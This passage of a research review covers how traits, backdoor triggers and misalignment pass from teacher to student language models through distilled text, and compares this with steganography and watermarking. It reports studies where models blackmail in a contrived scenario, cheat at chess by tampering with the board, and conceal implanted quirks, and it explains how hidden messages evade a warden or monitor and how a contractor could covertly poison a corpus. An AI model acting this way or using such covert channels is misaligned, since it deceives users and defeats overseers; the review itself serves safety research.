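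### Preferences and skills

A student model can learn a difficult skill from its teacher without picking up a simple preference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on chat answers and olympiad mathematics solutions from a Qwen teacher that had a favourite animal, after removing every text that mentioned the animal or a related word. After one pass through 16,000 examples, the student named the animal in 34% of its answers. After 16 passes through 1,000 examples, the same amount of training, it named the animal in only 2% and was just as good at mathematics.

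Each solution shows its method, so a student can learn the method from a few examples, whereas the preference depends on faint regularities spread over many texts. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that repetition leads the student to memorise particular wordings instead of learning those regularities. They also warn that the 34% may partly reflect how readily the student produces a certain word, the same doubt that arose about the owl experiment.

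Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 39,600 examples of letter counting. The teacher then answered general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of the remaining answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. The control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 26.6%. No system prompt raised the original model above 29.8%, so the student had learned more than just to take the task seriously.

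When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. They note that this restriction is unusual in practice, so a developer would probably see a recovered share closer to the 25% than to the 48%.

Mansurov and colleagues tested whether a student could pick up knowledge that its teacher had gained from a benchmark. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had it write 3,000 number lists. A smaller Qwen student trained on these lists got 56.3% of the separate test questions right, compared with 47.4% for a control whose teacher had not trained on ARC. The student may have learned some science or only a better way of answering multiple-choice questions. In the random-network experiment, too, the student picked up the answer format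 from sampled text without learning the function.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evidence from number lists is much weaker. The student's lead over its control was 1.5 percentage points, or three questions out of 198. With ordinary answers, the lead was five points. Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, but fine-tuning had not improved their teacher either (89.4% before, 88.6% after). Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once.

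### Where inherited misalignment appears

A model can give dangerous medical advice and still summarise a sports report faithfully. To test whether students inherit such patterns, Askin and colleagues paired each of their three subjects, or domains, with each of their four tasks, making 12 cells. They misaligned each teacher with 4,100 harmful responses from a single cell, then evaluated teachers and students on all 12.

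Misalignment spread easily from one domain to another but less easily from one task to another. Advice and tutoring were the main exception, perhaps because both involve telling the user directly what to do. Students showed the same pattern as their teachers. Llama students trained on sampled text gave misaligned answers 41.5% of the time if they had tutoring teachers and 15.4% if they had summarising teachers.

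Summarising teachers had less misalignment to pass on than tutoring teachers, with a rate of 22.7% compared with 69.4%. If the untrained model's rate on this test was about 6.7%, as it was in the researchers' smaller comparison, both groups of students picked up about 55% of their teachers' increase over that rate. The teacher's domain hardly mattered. In Qwen, students of medical, sports and finance teachers all had misalignment rates of about 27%.

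To separate the influence of the teacher from that of the text, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the text and another provide the probabilities. In the following comparison, the student was Qwen3-14B, and every model responded to the same general prompts:

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
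| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

The last four columns give the student's rate of misaligned answers in four cells of the grid. Changing the writer moved these rates by at most five percentage points, while changing the teacher moved the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50 points.

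The text mainly affects how much misalignment the student inherits, as the weaker transfer through mathematics problems showed. Even when the text was openly harmful, the teacher's probabilities had more effect. The researchers took 800 of the harmful exchanges that had misaligned a Llama student and trained the student on them again, this time with an aligned teacher's probabilities. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. A developer who trains on sampled text can't separate the teacher's influence from the text's in this way, because the teacher provides only text.

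### Cheating at chess and implanted quirks

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a disposition closer to real misconduct, cheating at chess. The model plays against an engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They searched for a steering vector that would make Qwen3.6-27B cheat. In each of 11 rounds they tried 16 random changes to the vector, played eight games with each, and moved the vector towards the changes that led to more wins and bolder cheating. The resulting teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

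Three students trained on 100,000 of this teacher's number lists and on its probabilities for the tokens that can occur in such lists. They cheated or tried to in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% of their games, and won 43.2% of them overall. The untrained model cheated in 10.9% of games. Control students cheated in at most 7.3%, whether their teachers had no steering vector or a random one of the same strength, so disturbing the teacher arbitrarily doesn't produce the effect.

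The setup favoured transfer because the teacher's trait was a single vector, which students copy especially well, and because the students received probabilities. The researchers report no results for students trained on the sampled numbers alone, so the recovered share of 55% can't be used as an estimate for plain text. Each student played only 64 games, so the standard error is about six percentage points.

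Prasanna and colleagues studied more elaborate dispositions in AuditBench, a collection of Llama-3.3-70B models with implanted quirks. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another flatters its users. They trained students on ordinary chat answers from 14 of these models, along with the probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. They then asked each student about itself and counted how often it described its teacher's quirk.

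Under the most direct system prompt, students described the quirk in an average of 65% of answers at their best checkpoint. They did so more readily than their teachers, which had been trained to conceal it. For 12 of the 14 quirks, a student whose teacher had no quirk almost never gave a matching description. Sharing the teacher's pre-trained base again made a large difference. A 70-billion-parameter student with that base but different later training described the quirk in 63% of answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama with another base did so in only 18%.

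One quirk was to become more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The training data consisted of single answers, which can't show this escalation, yet students described it more than 80% of the time. The experiment measured only whether students described the quirk, not whether they acted on it.

### Traits inherited from released models

In the experiments so far, researchers had given the teacher its trait. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead studied traits that Gemini had acquired in its normal development. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, most of the model's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, traces three traits to their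 source:

- **Date confusion:** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The team measured this with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** In a contrived office scenario, the model can use compromising information as leverage.
- **Distress:** The user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and another model rates its negative emotion from 0 to 10.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. They trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the original answers in that data, which two other models had written, and separately on new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the student and the prompts stayed the same, any difference had to come from the answers.

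Date confusion and blackmail appeared in the student trained on Gemini's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to behave like their teachers. However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers and committed blackmail more often. Distress hardly depended on the teacher, but it fell when the student trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's usual ones, whichever model had answered them.

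The team next looked for the prompts responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role play. When the researchers replaced only Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, date confusion disappeared, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for only these small sets of prompts was enough to produce the traits.

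Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Apparently, the remaining Gemini answers contain enough related behaviour to make up for the missing ones, whereas answers from another teacher show the student a different way to behave in those situations. Blackmail was particularly easy to pass on. It increased even when the student trained on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset and on Olmo's answers to all the other prompts.

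Google DeepMind regards these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initialisations. Tang et al. and Dong et al. found some transfer between unrelated models, which weakens this argument. Even so, ordinary answers can easily contain mild traces of a trait in their meaning, and these can pass between any two models.

Conmy repeated the work with open models, using sampled answers to 20,000 prompts from the same source. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in the test scenario, and training a Nemotron model on its answers raised that model's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting 844 role-play prompts barely changed the rate (26.2%). Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

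The blackmail did not pass to every student. Qwen3.5-9B-Base's blackmail rate stayed between 0% and 1%, and Llama-3.2-3B's reached at most 3.3%. The Llama student often produced gibberish in the scenario, so it may have lacked the skill to carry out a threat. A student that doesn't show a trait may therefore not have inherited it, or may have inherited it but not yet be able to act on it.

Censorship passed much more completely. In a test on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, a Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts. Llama-3.2-3B denied about 1% before training on the teacher's answers and 35% afterwards, which closed about 79% of the gap between them. Only four of the 20,000 answers had touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy had removed those. The teacher's true influence may be smaller than 79% if learning to answer questions at all makes a small model deny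 more facts. Other political content in the answers may also have carried the tendency. When Conmy added 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model, Llama's denial rate fell to about 5%.

Distress also passed to students, in a milder form. Students of Gemma 3 27B expressed more distress than students of a Llama model, although most of their negative remarks scored only one or two out of ten. This differs from Google DeepMind's result, perhaps because Gemma 3 27B is an unusually distressed teacher. Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed because it believed it was Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but did not change its distress.

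### Triggers

Mansurov and colleagues found the clearest loss. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so 98.5% to 100% of the time. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 number lists and 3,000 answers to general questions. Across four triggers, four students and both types of text, students trained on the sampled text refused 1.7% of requests with a trigger, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.2%. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average.

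A conditional disposition is hard to pass on because the teacher behaves almost normally when the trigger is absent. A preference for cats can slightly shift the logits in every number list, but a disposition with a well-hidden trigger leaves the logits in most lists nearly unchanged.

The difference in results between triggers supports this explanation. One trigger consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". An ordinary question containing one of these words may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing, which would show in the full distribution but rarely in the sampled answer. With this trigger, the Gemma student trained on probabilities for ordinary answers refused 85.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the invented word "BadMagic". Some of this transfer may be open leakage, because the researchers did not remove refusal words from the probabilities.

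Even then, the students did not pick up all of the teachers' behaviour. The teachers always refused with the same sentence, but no student ever reproduced it. The students acquired the tendency to refuse but worded their refusals differently.

A shortage of data may also explain why sampled text completely failed to pass on Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues' students did learn a French-speaking backdoor from sampled number lists, but only partly, and only after training on millions of lists. Mansurov and colleagues also trained all of their students' weights, which usually takes more text than LoRA. Their result therefore shows that 3,000 examples are too few, but three million might be enough.

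### Knowledge that the teacher suppresses

A loss can also be deliberate. Unlearning methods train a model to stop using some knowledge or ability, but they often only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a new student inherits the suppressed ability.

In one experiment, researchers pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with three methods. They distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using the forward KL divergence to train the student to match the suppressed model's full output distributions. They then fine-tuned all the models on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery. The suppressed models relearned Korean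 quickly, while the students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Results were similar when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

A further test shows why the random start matters. Lee and colleagues trained two students to match a teacher that had never learned the unwanted ability, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that had the ability. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, but the second student relearned the ability far faster than the first learned it, so imitation had changed its behaviour without erasing the ability from its weights.

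Most students in practice start from a pre-trained model, so distillation will not remove what they already know. Training from scratch is expensive, and Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A larger $\alpha$ removes the ability more thoroughly but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation.

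The suppressed ability did not transfer to these students, even though they received full distributions, which usually pass on more than sampled text does. It probably would not transfer through sampled text either, although Lee and colleagues did not test this. How well distillation works also depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, it worked less well after an unlearning method that left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones. The best method left the teacher with 1.3% and 80%.

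A badly damaged teacher passes its damage on to the student. *DUET* (2026) distilled a student from a model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which means training it to get the unwanted material wrong. The student unlearned poorly and, like its teacher, lost much of its general knowledge. Distilling only the teacher's behaviour on the unwanted material improved forgetting, but the student still did worse than one with a better-behaved teacher.

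### Values and their proxies

None of these experiments measures a model's values as a whole. Dubiński and colleagues are ultimately concerned with models that behave well except when they can gain by cheating, or that secretly serve a particular person or government. They chose tasks that are easier to measure, which they call "artificial proxies" for such misalignment. Prasanna and colleagues use a favourite animal as a stand-in for misalignment when they test how to keep it from passing from teacher to student.

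The misalignment rates of Askin and colleagues cover a wider range of behavior, since their judge considers whether an answer is safe, truthful and helpful. But a student that recklessly gives bad medical advice could have the same rate as one that deceives users to gain influence. A broader test would present teacher and student with many conflicts, such as between honesty and loyalty or between a user's wishes and other people's safety. It would then compare the student's choices with those of its own teacher and other models to see whether they most resemble its teacher's.

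Google DeepMind's results suggest that checking for a few traits can't replace such a test. Blackmail and date confusion depended on the teacher, while distress depended on the prompts. The team concludes that a single underlying "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain all three, so a student that inherits one of its teacher's traits may not inherit the others.

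## Steganography, watermarks and subliminal signals compared

Cloud and colleagues describe subliminal learning as the transmission of traits through hidden signals. This makes it sound like steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that an intended receiver can recover it. Steganography has an exact theory of what parts such a channel has, when it is undetectable and how much information it can carry. Subliminal learning has only some of those parts.

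### The parts of a steganographic channel

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) starts from the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Eve, the warden, reads all their letters and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message.

Alice sends Bob a hidden message. The cover text is an innocent letter she might have sent anyway, and the stegotext is the letter with the message hidden in it. Alice and Bob share a secret key, and Eve, the eavesdropper, knows everything about their method except that key. Eve must be uncertain about the message before she sees the text, and Bob must learn something about the message from the text.

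Eve wins if she can tell that a message exists, even if she can't read it, so encryption alone is not enough. Cachin gives the example of a scheme that encrypts its message perfectly but always produces a string with an odd number of ones. Innocent strings have an even number, so Eve would detect the message every time.

His criterion compares the probability distribution of cover texts, $P_C$, with that of stegotexts, $P_S$:

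$$\mathrm{KL}(P_C \,\|\, P_S) \leq \varepsilon$$

If the divergence is zero, the scheme is perfectly secure, and reading the letters gives Eve no advantage over guessing. If it is $\varepsilon$ bits and Eve never accuses an innocent prisoner, she misses a hidden message with a probability of at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. This minimum is one half for a divergence of one bit and one eighth for three bits.

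The criterion depends on knowing what innocent text looks like. A string of random bits can hide a message perfectly if prisoners normally send each other random bits, but as Cachin remarks, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". For language models, the cover distribution is the model's own next-token probabilities. Anyone who has the weights and the prompt knows these exactly, but hardly anyone else does.

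### How many bits a text can hide

When a language model writes, the software needs a random number to choose each token. Readers can't see that number and expect it to be random, so a sender who controls it could let it depend on a message. The capacity of the channel is the amount of randomness available, which is the entropy of the text:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

Cachin shows that a sender can hide up to $nH$ bits in cover text made of $n$ independent draws while keeping the divergence per draw as small as desired. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes schemes that approach the entropy limit with perfect security, and that need no shared secret if the message already looks like random noise. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) measures a scheme's efficiency by the mutual information between message and stegotext, which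 is how much the stegotext reduces uncertainty about the message.

The limit varies enormously with the kind of text:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy per token | Limit per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Owl" 67%, "cat" 24%, "dog" 9% | 1.20 bits | 1,200 bits |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| One token at 99.9%, another at 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 11 bits |
| A thousand equally likely numbers, one token each | 9.97 bits | about 10,000 bits |
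| Greedy decoding | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A thousand tokens of the first kind could hide about 150 characters of plain text, at eight bits per character. Number lists can hide the most data, although they look like the poorest carrier.

A disposition is a very short message by this standard. Specifying one of the 16 animals in Dong and colleagues' experiments takes four bits, which a sender and receiver with an agreed code could exchange in four positions where two tokens are equally likely. A biased teacher uses very little of this capacity. Shifting one token's probability from 50% to 51% conveys at most 0.0003 bits per token, so even an ideal reader would need about 14,000 such positions to identify the animal.

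### Subliminal learning part by part

| Part | Steganography | Watermark | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Someone who wants to convey a message | A developer who marks a model's output | A teacher with a trait, and usually nobody who wants to pass it on |
| Message | Bits of the sender's choice | "This text came from my model" | The trait |
| Key | Shared secret | Secret that only the developer holds | None |
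| Intended receiver | An accomplice | The developer | None |
| Decoder | A procedure that uses the key | A statistical test that uses the key | Gradient descent on a suitable student |

The base model is the closest thing to a key in subliminal learning. Number lists usually have little effect on unrelated models, much as the message hidden in a stegotext can't be read without the right key. However, nobody chooses the base model to serve as a key, and an open model isn't secret. The base model is also an inexact key, because traits can transfer weakly between unrelated models.

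The recipient of a steganographic message can read it, but a student model extracts no message from the teacher's data. Only training on the data has an effect: it changes the student's disposition, which someone must then measure by asking the student questions. When Cloud and colleagues put the whole dataset in a model's prompt instead, the model could not use it.

Subliminal signals also fail Cachin's criterion. If the biased teacher's text had exactly the same distribution as an unbiased teacher's, students of the two would turn out the same on average, and there would be no transfer. The divergence between the two distributions must therefore be greater than zero. An observer who knew both distributions could detect the trait with enough text, which is impossible with perfectly secure steganography. In practice, the signal is hard to detect because an observer rarely knows which trait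 to look for or has the probabilities of the same teacher without the trait.

A rival definition gives a different verdict. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object that for a language model's reasoning nobody has a reference sample of innocent text. To collect one, a researcher would already have to know which texts hide something. They propose to compare what two agents can do with a signal $Z$. One is the suspected receiver, and the other is a sentinel, an agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If $I$ is the improvement in an agent's performance from having $Z$, the steganographic gap is

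$$\Delta(Z) = I_{\text{receiver}}(Z) - I_{\text{sentinel}}(Z)$$

and any signal with a positive gap counts as steganographic. Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{receiver}}$ gives the fraction of the benefit that only the receiver can get.

Under Anwar and colleagues' definition, the Qwen teacher's answers in the letter-counting experiments by Dubiński and colleagues would be steganographic, although nobody had encoded anything in them. Compared with its control, the Qwen student gained 17.5 percentage points from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the Nemotron student gained 0.2. The gap is 17.3 points, or 99% of the Qwen student's benefit. Nemotron isn't an ideal sentinel, because it was much worse at counting before training, and Anwar and colleagues were considering agents that read a signal and act on it, not students that train on it.

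The two definitions disagree because the classical one concerns how a text was produced, while the newer one concerns who benefits from it. The newer definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a corpus is dangerous to a particular student model, but it doesn't help determine whether anyone is to blame.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, which happens to acquire a preference for owls, and then uses it to write training data for a student model. Nobody chooses a message to hide or expects anyone to receive one. In Cachin's terms, Alice is inactive and is sending her ordinary letters, which happen to have a recognisable style. This isn't steganography in the classical sense, even though training on the data changes the student.

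Suppose a contractor supplies synthetic data to a company, knows which base model the company will fine-tune, and picks a teacher with a political bias so that the company's model will acquire it. As in steganography, the contractor is a sender with a message and a reason to conceal it, though knowledge of the base model takes the place of a shared convention. The company is not complicit, so the case also resembles data poisoning, in which someone plants examples to change a model's behaviour. If the contractor later questions the finished model to detect the bias, the contractor is the receiver as well. The contractor need not generate any text, since logit-linear selection and the masking of random numbers can both transmit a trait through the choice of examples.

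The contractor's corpus could be identical, token for token, to one that a careless developer produced by accident. Evidence of intent would then have to come from outside the text, for example from records of how the contractor chose the teacher.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output to recognise it later. Like steganography, it has a sender, a secret key and a decoder, but Cachin treats watermarking as a separate problem because the existence of the mark is public. The adversary, Eve, knows about the mark and tries to remove it. According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, a perfectly undetectable channel can't have a higher capacity than the corresponding public watermark, so dropping the secrecy requirement can only help the sender.

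If another company trains a student on a developer's watermarked text, the student may start to produce the watermark itself. The developer added the watermark deliberately but didn't intend it for the student, which never sees the key. This transfer works like subliminal learning, with the advantage that the researcher knows exactly what signal was added to the text.

Some watermarks are themselves dispositions, such as the behavioural habits in *Asking Back* (2026), which a system prompt gives to the teacher. The paper's relative transfer rate is the student's rate of the habit divided by the teacher's. This equals the recovered share only if control students never show the habit.

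### How a watermark gets into a student

Most text watermarks use the key and the last few tokens, called the window, to compute pseudo-random numbers that influence the next token. In the green-list scheme, these numbers select part of the vocabulary as the green list, and the software adds a constant to the logits of all green tokens. If a green and a non-green token each have a probability of 50%, adding 2 to the green token's logit raises its probability to 88%. To test whether a text is watermarked, the developer counts its green tokens.

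Gumbel-max watermarking leaves the average probabilities unchanged. The key gives each token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p(v)}$$

Averaged over all possible keys, each token's probability is unchanged. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant that alternates between two keys, because with a single key the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

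A student can learn a watermark even if the scheme changes no probabilities on average. The average is over keys, and a developer may mark millions of texts with a single key. Under that key, the same window of preceding tokens favours the same next tokens whenever it recurs, and the student can learn this like any other regularity in its training data.

As with steganography, entropy is the limit. Sander and colleagues restate a bound on the score that a Gumbel-max detector computes. Over $T$ tokens, unmarked text scores $T$ on average, and marked text scores at least

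$$T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H_T$$

where $H_T$ is the text's total entropy in nats. For a thousand tokens like the owl, cat and dog example, the mark adds at least 537 points, about 17 times the standard deviation of unmarked text. For a thousand tokens with a 99.9% favourite, the bound guarantees only about five points, which would disappear in the noise.

### Early experiments with logits and samples

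*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared full distributions with sampled text as ways to pass a watermark from teacher to student, well before the same question arose for traits. Teacher and student were both Llama 2 7B. One set of students learned to match the watermarked teacher's full next-token distributions on ordinary web text, and another trained on 640,000 passages the teacher had written. Both sets trained on about 164 million tokens.

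The researchers then tested the students' own writing. The table gives the median p-value, the probability that unmarked text would look at least as strongly marked:

| Watermark | Teacher | Full distributions | Sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, window of 1 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, window of 2 | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, window of 2 | $10^{-75}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
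| Gumbel-max, window of 3 | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, window of 4 | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Full distributions worked better than sampled text for the green list at a window of one, but worse for Gumbel-max. This may be because a green list changes the probabilities of many tokens at once, so one sample shows only a small part of the change. With Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding text completely determine the next token, so the marked distribution gives that token a probability of one and a sample captures all of it.

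That explains why full distributions lose their advantage, but not why sampled text did better. The students given sampled text were also trained on passages that were watermarked throughout, and Gu and colleagues suspect that this matters. A third scheme follows a long secret sequence from a random starting point, and its watermarked passages contain clues to where the sequence started that ordinary web text lacks.

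Weak watermarks took more data to learn. For the green-list watermark with a window of two, the researchers trained five times longer on full next-token distributions, and the detection p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. Further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermarks.

In another experiment, a student model learned its teacher's watermark but little of its teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, leaving refusals out of the training data. Llama 2-Chat complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. The student complied with 71% of them, compared with 80% before training, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 when tested for the watermark. A watermark in a text is therefore poor evidence that the watermarked model wrote it.

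### Traces of watermarked training text

When a developer suspects that someone has copied its model, the suspected student has usually been trained on a mixture of sources. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call a text radioactive if training on it leaves a detectable trace. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, watermarked some of them, and fine-tuned Llama-1 on the mixture.

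Simply testing the student's output for the mark works badly because each window has its own green list, so the student can show the mark only after windows it saw in training. The researchers therefore fed marked text through the student and checked which token it predicted at each position. With access to the student's weights, they found a trace of the mark at $p < 10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the training text was marked, without knowing which texts the student had seen. With access only to its answers, they needed about 10% of the text to be marked.

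Short windows recur more often and leave stronger traces. For the Gumbel-max watermark, the p-value was about $10^{-47}$ with a window of one, $10^{-18}$ with two and $10^{-3}$ with four, although the marks were about equally easy to detect in the training text. After training on English text, the trace was far stronger in English than in four other languages. Full fine-tuning left a stronger trace than a form of LoRA did. The opposite happens with animal preferences when the student trains on only 10,000 number lists.

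The main difference between watermarks and traits is that a watermark can pass to a student that doesn't share the teacher's base model. A watermark consists of regularities in the text itself, such as which token tends to follow which pair of tokens, and any model that learns to predict the text can pick them up. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark passed from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, to an ordinary Llama student. But a watermark doesn't spread to new situations, as a love of owls does when a student trained on number lists is asked about animals. Watermark experiments are therefore good evidence that sampled text can pass on statistical patterns that readers don't notice, but weak evidence about how those patterns will affect a student's behavior.

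Other marks depend on more than the text. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) notes that marks in a model's weights, or in its responses to specially crafted inputs, may not survive distillation on ordinary inputs, because the training doesn't require the student to reproduce them. Mansurov and colleagues' trigger disappeared from sampled text in much the same way.

Filtering text for quality does not remove a watermark either. In the *TextSeal* experiments, a 14-billion-parameter teacher solved mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only complete, correct and unrepetitive solutions, which were less than half. Students trained on these solutions, about 2,000 in all, still acquired all three watermarks tested. They also improved at school mathematics by 11 to 15 percentage points, about as much as a student trained on unmarked solutions.

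### Watermark Basins

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most extensive measurements so far. According to the paper, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, so the question now concerns models in wide use.

Their test needs only the suspect's answers. For each answer, they compute a gradient, the change to the weights of a fixed, unmarked probe model that would make the answer more likely. They average these gradients over about 1,900 answers, then do the same for text the teacher writes with each of 1,000 keys, the real one and 999 decoys. After removing the 100 directions in which unmarked models differ most, they rank the keys by the cosine between their gradient and the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001.

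The researchers distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into students of 24 designs, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, and trained 1,200 students for each window length. At a threshold meant to accuse one innocent model in a thousand, the two methods detected these shares of the students:

| Window | Gradient test | 2024 test, which scores individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
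| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students that the gradient test missed had also failed to learn the mathematics. Sampling the teacher's text at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 barely reduced the new test's detection rate with a window of one (99% detected), but lowered it from 88% to 22% with a window of three.

With a window of three and the threshold relaxed to a 1% false positive rate, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked. It detected more than 90% of students when 75% was watermarked. Detection also rose with LoRA rank, from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. A student trained on a little of one teacher's text and much more from elsewhere would therefore probably go undetected by this test, although Sander and colleagues (2024) found traces of such mixtures when they had access to the weights.

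The name "basin" comes from an analysis of the weights. Chang and colleagues subtracted the weight change that training on unmarked text also causes, which left a direction specific to the key. A small step along this direction erased the trace, while much larger steps in the direction of ordinary task learning did not. Later reinforcement learning barely moved students along the key's direction, and detection stayed high. Further fine-tuning on general reasoning text largely removed the trace from what the students wrote, and the gradient test fell to about chance. The trace was still present in their weights, and a test with access to the weights and the original training text detected 82% to 97% of the students at the same threshold.

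At a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the rate was 4.3% for the typical key but about a quarter for the worst of 1,000 keys. A developer should check its own key on unrelated models before accusing anyone. The result also applies only to the subject tested, since students distilled on mathematics looked unmarked, or nearly so, when the researchers questioned them about code or in ordinary chat.

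All these tests need a secret that the developer created and fresh text from the teacher with and without that secret. Someone searching a corpus for an unknown disposition has no key to try and no decoys to compare it with.

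## What cleaning a synthetic corpus can and cannot remove

Developers who train on another model's output usually clean it first. Software discards texts that contain forbidden words, and a language model acting as judge discards texts whose meaning looks suspicious. Both filters accept or reject each text for its content, but a trait can lie in how often the teacher writes one harmless text rather than another, which no single text shows. Filtering by content therefore can't guarantee that the trait is gone.

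### What a filter leaves unchanged

Suppose a filter accepts every text in a set $A$ and rejects the rest. If the teacher writes text $x$ with probability $p_T(x)$, the share of $x$ in the filtered corpus is

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(A)} \quad \text{for } x \in A$$

The denominator is the same for all accepted texts, so the filter doesn't change how common they are relative to each other. Suppose an unbiased model writes two harmless number lists equally often, while an owl-loving teacher writes the first list six times for every five times it writes the second. If the filter accepts both lists, the ratio remains six to five. A stricter filter shrinks $A$ but doesn't change the ratios within it.

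Whether the remaining differences are large enough to pass on a trait is a matter for experiments. A developer could also choose $A$ by the probabilities instead of the content, and keep only texts that the teacher writes about as often as an unbiased model would. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give each response $r$ to a prompt $p$ a score that could serve this purpose:

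$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{trait}}, p) - \log P(r \mid s_{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

Here $s_{\text{trait}}$ is a system prompt that asks for the trait, and the second term is an average over several neutral prompts. The researchers adjusted the scores for length, sorted number lists by score into six groups of 10,000, and trained a student on each group. In Qwen2.5-7B, the student trained on the top group had a much stronger preference for owls than the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the top group's student showed any advantage. Discarding the highest-scoring lists should therefore weaken the preference, but computing the score requires a description of the trait.

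### A bias towards deletion

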